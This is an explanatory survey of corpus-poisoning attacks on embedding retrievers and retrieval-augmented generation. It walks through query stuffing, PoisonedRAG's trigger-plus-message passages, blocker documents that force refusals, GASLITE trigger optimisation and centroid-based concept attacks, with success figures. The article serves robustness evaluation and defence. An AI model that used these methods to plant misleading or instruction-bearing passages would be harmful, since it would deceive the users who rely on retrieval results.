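# Threat models and worst-case robustness evaluation for attacks on embedding retrievers

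## Background: embedding retrieval, corpus poisoning and the parts of a threat model

An embedding retriever is a model that turns queries and passages of text into vectors (lists of numbers) and returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Search engines use such models, as do chat assistants that look up documents before they answer. The collections they search often include text from strangers, so anyone with something to promote can write a passage that the model will rank highly and add it to the collection. Researchers showed in 2023 that this works. How well it works is harder to determine, because the measured result depends on the retriever, the skill of the simulated attacker, and what the tester lets that attacker know in advance.

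### From text to a ranking

Older search methods match words. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a passage by which of the query's words it contains, giving more weight to rare words. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give an example that is hard for such a method. The question is about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, and the answer is in a passage about the actor who played the "villain" Sauron. An embedding retriever can learn to put the question and the passage close together even though they use different words for the same idea.

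Their own retriever, DPR, consists of two neural networks, one for questions and one for passages, which each output a vector of 768 numbers. Training raises the similarity score between the vectors of a question and a relevant passage, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. Karpukhin and colleagues split the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words, computed every passage's vector in advance and stored the vectors in an index, so a new question requires computing only one new vector and running a fast search. On a set of real Google queries, DPR put a passage containing the answer among its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

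In notation close to that of Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, a retriever $R$ with a collection (or corpus) $P$ answers a query $q$ with

$$\text{Top-}k(q \mid P, R) = \text{the } k \text{ passages } p \in P \text{ with the largest } Emb_R(q)\cdot Emb_R(p),$$

where $Emb_R$ is the vector that the model computes for a text. The dot in the middle is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. It grows when the vectors point the same way, and also when either of them gets longer. Many retrievers use cosine similarity instead, which divides the dot product by both lengths and so leaves only the angle. For vectors of length 1 the two measures are the same thing.

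A toy example with two-dimensional vectors shows that the difference matters to an attacker. The example has a query vector (0.6, 0.8), three ordinary passages A, B and C, and one attacker passage X.

| Passage | Vector | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| B | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| C | (−0.2, 0.9) | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| X | (2.0, 0.5) | 1.60 | 0.78 |

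With $k = 2$, a dot-product retriever returns X and A. A cosine retriever returns A and B, because X's vector is long but points somewhat away from the query. To be retrieved under cosine similarity, the attacker would need a passage with an embedding such as (0.7, 0.7), which scores 0.99 and ranks second. Most of the work in a real attack is finding text that the model maps to roughly the right vector, since attackers can't submit vectors directly.

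Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model the passages that a retriever finds. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined DPR to a text generator. The retriever fetches the top passages (5 or 10 during training), each passage goes into the generator's input next to the question, and the generator writes the answer. One advantage they report is that an operator can update what the system draws on by replacing the index, without retraining. An attacker who adds a passage to the index can also change what the system draws on without retraining it.

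### Poisoning the corpus

Corpus poisoning means adding attacker-written passages to the collection that a retriever searches. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in this sense in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They distinguished it from data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training examples. Corpus poisoning leaves the retriever's weights unchanged. It takes effect once the index includes the new passage and should end when someone deletes that passage, whereas a model trained on poisoned data stays damaged until its owners retrain it.

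To poison a corpus, an attacker only needs to be able to publish text in it. Zhong and colleagues give Wikipedia and Reddit as examples. Ben-Tov and Sharif add public codebases, software documentation, ordinary web pages and customer-service records, which are private but partly written by customers. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) mentions product descriptions planted in an online shop's catalogue.

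The usual evidence that outsiders can plant text at scale is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which describes two methods: buying expired web domains that a dataset still links to, and editing Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot of it. The paper studies training data, so it shows that planted text can get into a large collection but not where a retriever would rank it. The Wikipedia method does seem to apply to retrieval, because an operator who builds an index from a snapshot will index whatever was on the page at that moment, even if an editor removed it an hour later. Results on open corpora provide little evidence about collections that only a company's own staff can write to.

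### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences of machine-learning systems, requires one because a claim of robustness without it is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The claim is trivially false if it covers every possible attacker, because some attacker could replace the model.

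Ben-Tov and Sharif give their attacker two goals. The first is visibility: a planted passage should appear among the top results. The second, which they call informativeness, is that the passage should carry a message the attacker chose. They build each passage as a fixed message followed by a trigger, a stretch of text optimised only to raise the ranking. An attacker may also want stealth, for example fluent wording that a filter won't flag.

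Requiring a passage to carry a message can make an attack much less successful. Zhong and colleagues attacked Contriever, a widely used retriever, with a single passage that could contain any words, and it reached the top 20 for 84.2% of test queries. When the passage had to open with a sentence of misinformation, the figure fell to 11.7%. With ten passages, it fell from 98.1% to 59.6%. The search for the constrained passages also started from blank filler instead of natural text, but in a separate test with ten passages, that change alone lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points. A success rate for passages that carry no message therefore overstates what a propagandist could do with the same method and budget.

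An attacker targeting a RAG system also aims to steer the answer. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) tests this in two settings. In the first, the attacker's documents are in the corpus and must rank high enough to be retrieved. In the second, they are placed directly among the retrieved results, which isolates their effect on the language model. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the final response contains the attacker's chosen answer and omits the correct one. Neither measure is interchangeable with visibility, although a passage can steer the answer only if the retriever returns it.

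A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the retriever's weights, and a black-box attacker doesn't. Ben-Tov and Sharif assume white-box access, partly because they want the worst case and partly because many deployed systems run public models. One of the retrievers they attack, MiniLM, had over 300 million downloads by February 2025. An attacker without the weights may build passages on a substitute model and hope they work on the real one. If the passages fail, the substitute may be the reason. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) warns that a weak substitute can make the target look much safer than it is. Although their attacker has the weights, Ben-Tov and Sharif assume it can't see the corpus, reasoning that collections such as Wikipedia change all the time. Carlini and colleagues hold that a tester should assume the attacker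 knows how any defences work, which is standard practice in computer security.

In most of this literature, the attacker can only insert text, and can't edit other people's passages, alter the retriever or change the user's query. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an attack program usually searches over tokens. Some token sequences become different tokens, with a different vector, when they are written out as text and tokenized again. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore score the text itself, and they criticise Zhong and colleagues for assuming that the attacker controls the tokens, an ability that someone posting on a forum lacks.

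The last part of the threat model is the budget, the number of passages the attacker may add. Papers often report it as a share of the corpus, which can mislead because corpora differ so much in size. Five passages make up 0.1% of SciFact, a test collection of 5,183 scientific documents, but about 0.00006% of MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages. The budget also needs a unit, such as passages per target query. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, allow five passages per target query. That is 0.1% of SciFact when they attack one query at a time, but 1,500 passages, or 22% of the poisoned corpus, when they attack all 300 test queries at once. At that scale, passages aimed at one query start to appear in the results for others.

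### How much the attacker knows about the queries

Of all these assumptions, knowledge of the queries probably separates published attacks the most. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three levels.

| Their name | What the attacker has | Which queries count in the score | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knows All" | the exact wording of the target queries, usually just one | the same queries | single-query attack |
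| "Knows What" | a subject, and a sample of queries about it | other queries about that subject | concept attack |
| "Knows (Almost) Nothing" | a sample of queries of every kind | other queries of every kind | indiscriminate attack |

The tester scores a concept attack or an indiscriminate attack on held-out queries, which were not used to build the attacker's passages. For the concept attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight concepts that recur in MS MARCO's search queries, such as Harry Potter. They gave the attacker half the queries on each concept and scored the attack on the other half. For the indiscriminate attack, they gave the attacker about 25,000 training queries and scored the attack on roughly 7,000 new ones.

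They argue that the concept attack is the realistic one. Someone spreading lies about a politician wants to reach everyone who searches for that politician. Someone trying to slip instructions into a calendar assistant wants their text to be retrieved for questions about meetings. Such attackers can't know exactly how each query will be phrased, and they don't need to target queries on every subject. The argument is persuasive for promotion and propaganda, but less so where a question has one obvious wording or an attacker cares about a single well-known query.

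Li and colleagues say that even access to a sample of real user queries is a strong assumption, especially in systems that keep queries private, and they test a version of the attack that uses passages instead of queries. In effect, Ben-Tov and Sharif answer that an attacker can have a language model write plausible queries on the subject. This works when the target is a concept, because it is clear what to ask the model for.

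An attacker may also have partial knowledge of the query, knowing more than its subject but less than its exact wording. Sung and colleagues give their attacker two or four words of the query. Queries in their medical collection, NFCorpus, have on average only 2.5 informative words, so for 57.6% of them two words include all the informative words. How much a fixed number of words reveals therefore depends on the length of the query.

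Attacks on text retrieval differ in what they assume the attacker knows about the queries. Before 2023, they mostly made small edits to a passage to change its rank for one query or a few. Zhong and colleagues moved to the indiscriminate setting, where new passages are scored on unseen queries, and Li and colleagues later found their results largely reproducible. In 2024 attention turned to RAG, and most attacks again assumed a known query. *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues, and *Machine Against the RAG*, by Shafran and colleagues, both target a single known query. *Phantom*, by Chaudhari and colleagues, targets queries that contain a chosen word, which comes closer to targeting a concept. All three focus on what the language model does with the passage, and for retrieval they either copy the query into the passage or use an established token-swapping method. Ben-Tov and Sharif wrote in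 response to this at the end of 2024. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text against models, reuses the Harry Potter queries from their concept setting. Other later work still assumes a known query. The attacker in *Divide and Doubt* knows the exact question, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats fixed-query attacks as a separate category.

### Success at k, and what "worst case" means

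The usual score is success at $k$, the share of queries for which at least one attacker passage is among the top $k$ results. If a tester runs 40 held-out queries and 26 of them return a planted passage in the top ten, success at 10 is 65%. Ben-Tov and Sharif call this score appeared@k, Zhong and colleagues call it the top-k attack success rate, and Sung and colleagues call it target exposure. Zhong and colleagues use a $k$ of 20, while Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly use 10, to match a typical first page of search results. Because the score never falls as $k$ increases, figures at different cut-offs can't be compared directly.

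Success at 10 is also a coarse score, because one planted passage in tenth place counts as much as five in the top five. The results may also still include relevant passages. In one of Sung and colleagues' tests, success at 10 was 100%, yet 54.7% of the queries still had a relevant document among their ten results.

Worst-case vulnerability is the highest success that any attacker within the threat model could reach. With $D$ for the distribution of target queries, $B$ for the budget and $A$ for the set of planted passages, it is

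$$V_k = \max_{A} \; \Pr_{q \sim D}\big[\, A \cap \text{Top-}k(q \mid P \cup A, R) \neq \emptyset \,\big],$$

where the maximum runs over every set of at most $B$ passages that meets the attacker's other constraints, such as carrying the message. Nobody can compute this by brute force. A trigger of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 allows about $10^{448}$ combinations, and Ben-Tov and Sharif show that choosing the best set of several passages is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. An attacker who has only a sample of the queries can't even evaluate the quantity, let alone maximise it.

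Testers can run an attack. The passages it produces are one of the candidates in the maximum, so their success rate can't exceed $V_k$. If an attack succeeds on 60% of queries, $V_k$ is at least 60% under that threat model, within the sampling error of the test set. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, since a better attack may exist. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point in terms of robustness, stating that robustness measured with an attack is an upper bound on worst-case robustness.

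The inequality holds within one threat model but doesn't carry over to a stricter one. $V_k$ may be lower when the attacker doesn't know the exact query, so a perfect score against known queries gives no lower bound for an attacker who knows only the subject. A poor score from an attacker without the weights also doesn't show what an attacker with them could do.

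## Attacks on a single known query

The easiest attacker to simulate knows the exact wording of a query and only needs to get one planted passage into that query's results. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks on RAG systems, ten of which require the target query in advance. The other three target any query that contains a chosen phrase.

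### A part that ranks and a part that misleads

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, give the standard construction. Their attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook. The attacker can't read the corpus or query the language model, and in the black-box version has no access to the retriever either. With target questions $q_1, \dots, q_M$ and false answers $a_1, \dots, a_M$, the attacker wants the set of planted passages $A$ that solves

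$$\max_{A}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\,LLM\big(q_i,\ \text{Top-}k(q_i \mid P\cup A, R)\big) = a_i\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the language model, given the question and the retrieved passages, produces the false answer, and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who sees neither the corpus nor the language model can't optimise this objective directly, so Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions on each passage. The retriever has to return the passage for the target question, and a language model has to give the false answer when the passage is its only context. These conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question would rank very high but contain no answer.

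The attacker joins two pieces of text, $S \oplus I$. The attacker first makes the message, $I$, by asking a language model for a short text that supports the false answer, and trying again if the text doesn't work. The trigger, $S$, is simply the question in the black-box version, and it goes in front of the message. With five such passages per question in a collection of about 2.7 million texts, the system gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions.

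*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) uses the same two-part design to stop a system from answering, and calls the planted text a blocker document. A business owner might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary, and someone with a criminal record might want questions about it to go unanswered. A refusal is harder to notice than a false answer because language models often decline to answer and a refusal contains no claim to check.

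The blocker document starts with a copy of the query. The rest of it has to make the language model decline to answer, even though most of the retrieved passages are genuine and may well contain the answer. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of writing this second part. The first is to give the model an explicit instruction, and the second is to ask another language model to write the text. The third is to start from 50 filler tokens and replace one token at a time, trying several replacements and keeping the one that brings the system's reply closest to a refusal. The attacker therefore needs to be able to query the system and edit the document many times, but doesn't need to know which retriever or language model the system uses.

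The blocker documents needed only a copy of the target query to be retrieved. They reached the top five for over 97% of their target queries and never for unrelated ones.

Shafran and colleagues allow only one planted document per query, reasoning that a batch of fake reviews would look suspicious. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) sets the same limit.

### Why copying the query works

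If the model encodes queries and passages in the same way, a passage consisting only of the query has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with it, and no genuine passage can score higher. Such a passage would be useless to most attackers because it contains no message from them. The threat therefore depends on how much of this advantage remains when the passage also includes the attacker's message.

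Many retrievers compute a passage's vector by averaging the vectors of its tokens. If an attacker puts a message and a copy of the query in one passage, its vector is a mixture of the two, closer to the query than the message alone would be but not as close as the copy alone. Whether the retriever returns the passage depends on how close the genuine passages are to the query.

A query is harder to hijack by copying it into a passage when the collection already answers it well, though the margin can be narrow. Ben-Tov and Sharif report figures for a retriever called E5, which assigns high scores even to unrelated texts, so the attacker's messages alone had an average similarity of 0.685 to the target queries. Adding a copy of the query raised the average to 0.881. For a query about the name of a film cowboy's horse, the best genuine passages scored 0.905, 0.889 and 0.889, so a passage at 0.881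 would have ranked just behind them. For a query about how people respond when parents bring a baby home, the best genuine passage scored only 0.859, so a passage at 0.881 would have ranked first.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that filling the available space with repetitions of the query worked worse than using it once. By the averaging argument, repetition should have helped, because the message then makes up less of the passage. They don't explain why it didn't. Perhaps a text that repeats one question ten times gets a vector unlike that of an ordinary question, but nobody seems to have tested this.

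Much of a passage's high ranking can also come from the message itself. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted the copied question from the front of the passages that Zou and colleagues had released, and the retriever still returned 93% of them for their target questions. That makes sense, because a text arguing that Tim Cook runs OpenAI is already about who runs OpenAI. An attacker who wants to attach an advertisement or an insult to an unrelated question doesn't have the advantage of a message that is on-topic by default.

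### Nine retrievers and fifty queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the harder case. They drew 50 queries at random from MS MARCO and planted one passage for each. Each passage opened with a toxic statement from an existing dataset, chosen without regard to the query. They compared four versions: the statement alone, and the statement followed by the query (query stuffing), by a trigger from Zhong and colleagues' token-swapping method, or by a trigger from GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's own optimiser. GASLITE uses the retriever's weights to adjust a 100-token trigger, bringing the passage's vector as close to the query's as it can.

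The message alone never reached the top ten for any query on any retriever. The table gives the other results, as percentages of queries.

| Retriever | Query stuffing, top 10 | Query stuffing, first place | Zhong and colleagues' method, top 10 | GASLITE, first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 96 | 59 | 49 | 100 |
| Arctic | 90 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| E5 | 59 | 27 | 35 | 100 |
| Contriever-MS | 59 | 14 | 73 | 100 |
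| GTR-T5 | 57 | 29 | 27 | 100 |
| MPNet (dot product) | 45 | 12 | 98 | 100 |
| MiniLM | 33 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| MPNet (cosine) | 33 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| ANCE | 31 | 6 | 100 | 100 |

Stuffing requires no access to the retriever and almost no computation, but it put an irrelevant insult in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries. With GASLITE, the planted passage ranked first every time. Fifty successes out of fifty make a true success rate below about 94% unlikely for any one retriever.

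The stuffing figures are lower than the 97% that Shafran and colleagues report, even for GTR, which both papers tested. Shafran and colleagues put the query before a message written to produce a refusal, while Ben-Tov and Sharif put it after a message written to produce an insult. The queries also differed, and neither paper separates the effects of these differences. The strength of query stuffing clearly varies, so a stuffing result means little without a description of the accompanying message.

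On dot-product retrievers, a passage with a long enough vector can outscore an exact copy of the query. Contriever-MS gave the cowboy query a score of 2.36 against itself, 1.97 against the best genuine passage, and 4.29 against the GASLITE passage.

### What a perfect score leaves out

Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the setting as a question about how similar a text with a fixed beginning and a free ending can become to an arbitrary other text. For all nine models, it can become similar enough to rank first. This settles worst-case vulnerability under a threat model where the attacker has the weights, the exact query and 100 free tokens. However, a test that every retriever fails on every query can't show which retriever is safer.

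Stuffing, a weaker attack, does separate the retrievers, but another weak attack separates them differently, so using a weaker attack doesn't solve the problem. Zhong and colleagues' method succeeds on at least 98% of queries against each of the four retrievers that look safest against stuffing (ANCE, MiniLM and the two MPNets). The three that look safest against that method (GTR-T5, E5 and Contriever) are among the five worst against stuffing. With only 50 queries, gaps of about ten points may be noise, but a jump from 31% to 100% isn't. Someone choosing a retriever from either column would mostly be learning which attack it resists.

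Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the experiment on three more recent retrievers, two of them built on large language models, and found that these are also vulnerable. On Qwen3-Embedding, stuffing alone reached the top ten for every query and first place for 98%. GASLITE came first for 96%, one query fewer, so optimisation brought no improvement. On Stella, stuffing reached the top ten for 80% of queries and first place for 38%, while GASLITE came first for 96%. On GTE-ModernBERT, stuffing reached the top ten for 47% and first place for 16%, while GASLITE came first for every query. Three models are too few to show a trend, but these results give no reason to expect that a more capable retriever will be less vulnerable to a copied query.

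### Counting the damage to the ranking

Sung and colleagues used copied queries as a stress test that anyone can inspect and repeat. They attacked one query at a time, adding five passages per target query to SciFact, whose queries are scientific claims, and to the medical collection NFCorpus. The embedding retriever was BGE-small, which has 33 million parameters.

When the passages contained only the query, at least one of them reached the top ten for every query in both collections. This is close to guaranteed, for the reason given above. The more informative version added a payload, a piece of text from a benchmark for hidden instructions. Success at 10 stayed at 100% on SciFact and fell to 98.8% on NFCorpus. NFCorpus's queries are much shorter than SciFact's, so the payload makes up more of an NFCorpus passage, which may explain the difference.

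Since success at 10 was at or near its maximum, the more useful measure is what happened to the genuine documents. Sung and colleagues report nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is high when relevant documents are near the top of the ranking:

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} rel_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible ranking}}.$$

In the simplest case, $rel_i$ is 1 if the document at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise. If a query has one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document ranks first, 0.63 when second, 0.36 when sixth, and 0 when it is outside the top ten.

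Planting five bare copies of each query cut nDCG@10 from 0.713 to 0.269 on SciFact, and from 0.345 to 0.137 on NFCorpus. Displacement alone would produce roughly this drop. If the copies take the first five places, a document that was first moves to sixth, and its contribution shrinks to 0.36 of its original value. Multiplying SciFact's original 0.713 by that factor gives about 0.25, close to the measured score. The drop therefore reflects the number of planted passages at least as much as any weakness particular to BGE-small.

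The payload made almost no difference on SciFact, where the score was 0.271. On NFCorpus it made the attack less disruptive, with a score of 0.205 instead of 0.137.

Sung and colleagues also varied the number of passages per query on a retriever that merges keyword search with an older statistical method for matching related words. On SciFact, success at 10 was 100% with one, three or five passages, while nDCG@10 fell from 0.328 with one passage to 0.232 with three and 0.183 with five. Plain keyword search was also vulnerable, with five passages reducing BM25's nDCG@10 on SciFact from 0.662 to 0.255. Copying the query is an old trick from web search, so the problem predates embedding retrievers.

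### When an attacker would know the wording

Shafran and colleagues defend the known-query assumption by pointing to systems whose queries are predictable. A company may use RAG to fill in a standard questionnaire, so the same questions go to the retriever every time. Developers may also build a fixed set of phrasings into a product because those give the best results. Queries would also be predictable if an automated agent filled a template with a product name and sent the result to a search tool, since anyone who learns the template knows the query almost word for word.

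A targeted falsehood is another plausible case. Zou and colleagues give the example of someone who wants investors to believe that a particular company is facing bankruptcy. Such an attacker cares about a handful of questions and can guess their most common wordings. Covering each extra wording requires a few more passages, and the attacker doesn't need to mislead everyone who asks.

But the questions that are easiest to predict may also be the ones with correct answers in many passages of a large collection, which makes the attack harder. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding more passages with correct answers to standard datasets. On the questions that Zou and colleagues also used, the black-box PoisonedRAG attack produced the false answer 62% of the time with the original collection and 11% of the time with the enlarged one. Part of the drop came from retrieval, where the score for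 finding the planted passages fell from 0.96 to 0.48. Benchmarks with only one or two good passages per question probably overstate the success of attacks on popular questions.

At least 8 of the 21 published defence evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed used passages containing the target question word for word. Such copies are easy to spot, so a filter may score well on these evaluations just by detecting the copied question.

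Ben-Tov and Sharif raise the more basic objection that users vary their wording, so success against one wording doesn't show that the attack works on others. The finding that blocker documents never appear for unrelated queries doesn't answer this objection, because most real users' queries are neither identical to the tested query nor unrelated to it.

Evidence from partial wordings suggests that an attacker who knows only some of a query's words can still have some success. Sung and colleagues took the 162 SciFact queries with at least eight informative words and gave the attacker only a few of those words, chosen at random. With two words, about 20% of the informative ones, five planted passages reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries. With four words, about 40%, the figure was 89.5%. But these results come from a small collection and from the merged keyword and statistical retriever,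 where shared words count directly. They don't show how well a passage written for one wording would work for another on an embedding retriever that searches millions of passages.

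## Attacks on every query about a concept

Users rarely word a question exactly as an attacker expected, but the attack still seems to work after light rewording. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, planted passages for medical questions, each containing the question followed by text of the attacker's choice, such as an invented diagnosis. They had GPT-4 rephrase the questions before the search. In most of their test combinations, the planted passage was still among the top two results about 80% of the time.

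Xian and colleagues call this attack universal because the passage can carry almost any message, but each passage targets only one question and its paraphrases. An attacker who wants to reach everyone who asks about a certain drug would need a separate passage for each question people might ask about it.

In a concept attack, the attacker tries to use a handful of passages to reach everyone who asks about a subject. The target is the distribution $D$ of all queries about that subject. Nobody can list all of these queries, so the attacker builds the passages from a sample $Q$, and the attack is scored on held-out queries about the same subject.

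### From the probability of success to a centroid

No optimiser can work directly on $V_k$, the worst-case success rate defined earlier, so Ben-Tov and Sharif convert it into an objective that an optimiser can handle. Some steps in the conversion are exact, and others are approximations.

Write $s(q,p)$ for the similarity between a query and a passage. In a given collection, every query has a $k$-th best genuine passage, and that passage's score is a threshold, $\varepsilon_k(q)$. A planted passage gets into the top $k$ when it beats the threshold, because fewer than $k$ genuine passages then stand above it. With a budget of $B$ passages, the attacker's problem becomes

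$$\max_{|A|\le B}\ \mathbb{E}_{q\sim D}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\max_{p\in A} s(q,p) > \varepsilon_k(q)\big\}\Big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a query that the attacker wins and 0 for any other. Apart from ties, this is the same problem as before, as long as the collection doesn't change.

The attacker can't average over $D$, so the sample has to stand in for it:

$$\max_{|A|\le B}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big\{\max_{p\in A} s(q,p) > \varepsilon_k(q)\big\}.$$

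Optimizing a passage on a sample of queries introduces sampling error. If the attacker has 61 queries about Harry Potter, the best passage for those 61 may work less well on the queries that other people type. Scoring the passage on held-out queries reveals this drop, which scoring on the attacker's own sample would hide.

Ben-Tov and Sharif next restrict the attacker to a single passage and drop the threshold, which is the most costly simplification. Their attacker can't read the corpus and so doesn't know the thresholds. Even with the thresholds in hand, a count that jumps from 0 to 1 gives a gradient-based search nothing to follow. They therefore maximise the similarities themselves:

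$$\max_{p}\ \sum_{q\in Q} Emb_R(q)\cdot Emb_R(p).$$

Zhong and colleagues had already used the average of these similarities as their objective. It is smooth and needs no access to the corpus, but it can give credit for improvements that win no queries. If two queries both have a threshold of 0.85, raising one similarity from 0.90 to 0.95 wins nothing, while raising the other from 0.82 to 0.87 wins a query, yet both count the same. The objective also doesn't account for differences in thresholds, so the attacker will spend effort even on queries that may be out of reach because the collection answers them well.

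The last step is exact. A sum of dot products with the same vector equals one dot product with the sum, so the objective is the same, up to a constant factor, as

$$\max_{p}\ c\cdot Emb_R(p), \qquad c=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}Emb_R(q).$$

The vector $c$ is the centroid, the average of the query vectors. The attacker computes it once and then looks for a text whose vector aligns with $c$. Testing a candidate text takes one comparison with $c$, however many queries are in the sample.

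On a cosine retriever, where all vectors have length 1, the best possible passage has a vector that points in the same direction as the mean query vector $c$, and its average similarity to the queries equals the length of $c$. That length is close to 1 if the queries all point in nearly the same direction, and falls towards 0 as they spread out. On a dot-product retriever, the attacker can also raise the score by making the passage's vector longer, and the formula sets no upper limit.

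### Three queries in a plane

Fully maximising the centroid objective can't guarantee a place in the top $k$ in general, contrary to what Ben-Tov and Sharif write, because the objective no longer contains the threshold for entering the top $k$. A small example shows when the centroid works and when it doesn't.

If query vectors have length 1 and lie in a plane, and a passage needs a cosine similarity above 0.85 to reach the top $k$, then it ranks there for every query within about 32 degrees of its direction.

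| Queries at | Passage at | Similarities | Average | Queries won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 30°, 60° | 30° (the centroid) | 0.87, 1.00, 0.87 | 0.91 | 3 of 3 |
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 60° (the centroid) | 0.50, 1.00, 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 of 3 |
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 30° | 0.87, 0.87, 0.00 | 0.58 | 2 of 3 |

A single passage at the centroid of the queries is retrieved for all of them when they lie close together, but only for the middle query when they are twice as far apart. In the second case, a passage at 30 degrees is retrieved for two of the three queries, although its average similarity is lower than the centroid's. An attacker who knew the thresholds would put the passage there, but one who maximised average similarity would always choose the centroid.

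The same failure can occur with real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions, and with a different threshold for each query. In one simulation, Ben-Tov and Sharif divided queries on many subjects into 100 groups and placed a vector exactly at each group's centroid. Those vectors reached the top ten for only 1.3% of held-out queries on MiniLM and 1.1% on the cosine version of MPNet.

The objective predicts success much better when the queries share a subject. During Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-passage attacks, similarity to the centroid and success on held-out queries rose together. *TROPT* compares 14 optimisers on eight concepts and four embedding models. Ranking the optimisers by how close they came to the centroid gave almost the same order as ranking them by held-out success, with a rank correlation of 0.95. So an attacker who gets closer to the centroid can expect to win more queries.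 How many more depends on how spread out the queries are and how strong the competing passages are.

### Dividing the queries among several passages

In the example with queries at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, one passage at 30 degrees and another at 120 are enough to win all three queries. An attacker who can insert more than one passage therefore has to decide which queries each passage should target.

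Ben-Tov and Sharif follow Zhong and colleagues in grouping the query vectors with k-means. The method starts with $B$ centres, assigns each query vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The attacker then writes one passage per group, aimed at that group's centre.

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $\|a-b\|^2 = 2-2\,a\cdot b$, so vectors close together also have high similarity. Ben-Tov and Sharif see this as a reason to prefer k-means. An optimiser seldom finds text whose embedding exactly matches the centroid, but in a tight cluster, an embedding near the centroid can still be close enough to most of the queries.

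There are more than $10^{54}$ ways to split 61 queries into ten groups, which is too many to try. Ben-Tov and Sharif claim that choosing the best passages is NP-hard, based on a comparison with set cover. The task in set cover is to choose at most $B$ sets from a list of overlapping sets so that together they contain every element. In the attack, the elements are queries, and each possible passage corresponds to the set of queries it would win. They argue that an efficient way to choose the best passages would also solve set cover, which is known to be NP-hard.

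The usual approximation for set cover is a greedy method that repeatedly picks the set covering the most remaining elements. An attacker can choose passages the same way, but only if they know the thresholds, which requires access to the corpus. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave the greedy method that access and compared it with k-means and other clustering methods on mixed queries. They used exact vectors in place of text so that the quality of the text search didn't affect the results. K-means performed best overall.

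The greedy method was slightly better than k-means for some retrievers when the budget was small, by about 0.5% on MiniLM. Even this small gain matters on MiniLM, because exact k-means centroids succeed on so few queries there. An attack built on k-means can therefore fall short of the worst case even if the optimiser reaches the centroids exactly.

An attack can cluster queries without being a concept attack. *Led to Mislead* (2026), a paper on attacks against ranking models, has a category for corpus poisoning aimed at clusters of related queries. The category's examples include methods that use clustering to build passages for many queries. In Zhong and colleagues' indiscriminate attack, each passage targets one cluster, but the clusters together cover queries on every subject.

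### Eight concepts in a collection of 8.8 million passages

To choose concepts for their main experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif extracted the nouns from the search queries in MS MARCO, dropped those that appeared fewer than 100 times, and set aside the most and least frequent of the rest. They then picked eight of the remaining nouns with clear and varied meanings: Potter, iPhone, vaccine, sandwich, flower, mortgage, Boston and golf. The number of queries per concept ranges from 116 for sandwich to 494 for vaccine. They preferred this simple procedure to a neural topic model, which might have favoured some of the retrievers under test.

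For each concept, a language model wrote a short negative opinion to serve as the message, for example that mortgages trap people in debt. As in the single-query test, a 100-token GASLITE trigger followed the message, but this time it was fitted to the centroid of a group of queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed the attacker 1, 5 or 10 passages and scored the result on the held-out half of each concept's queries.

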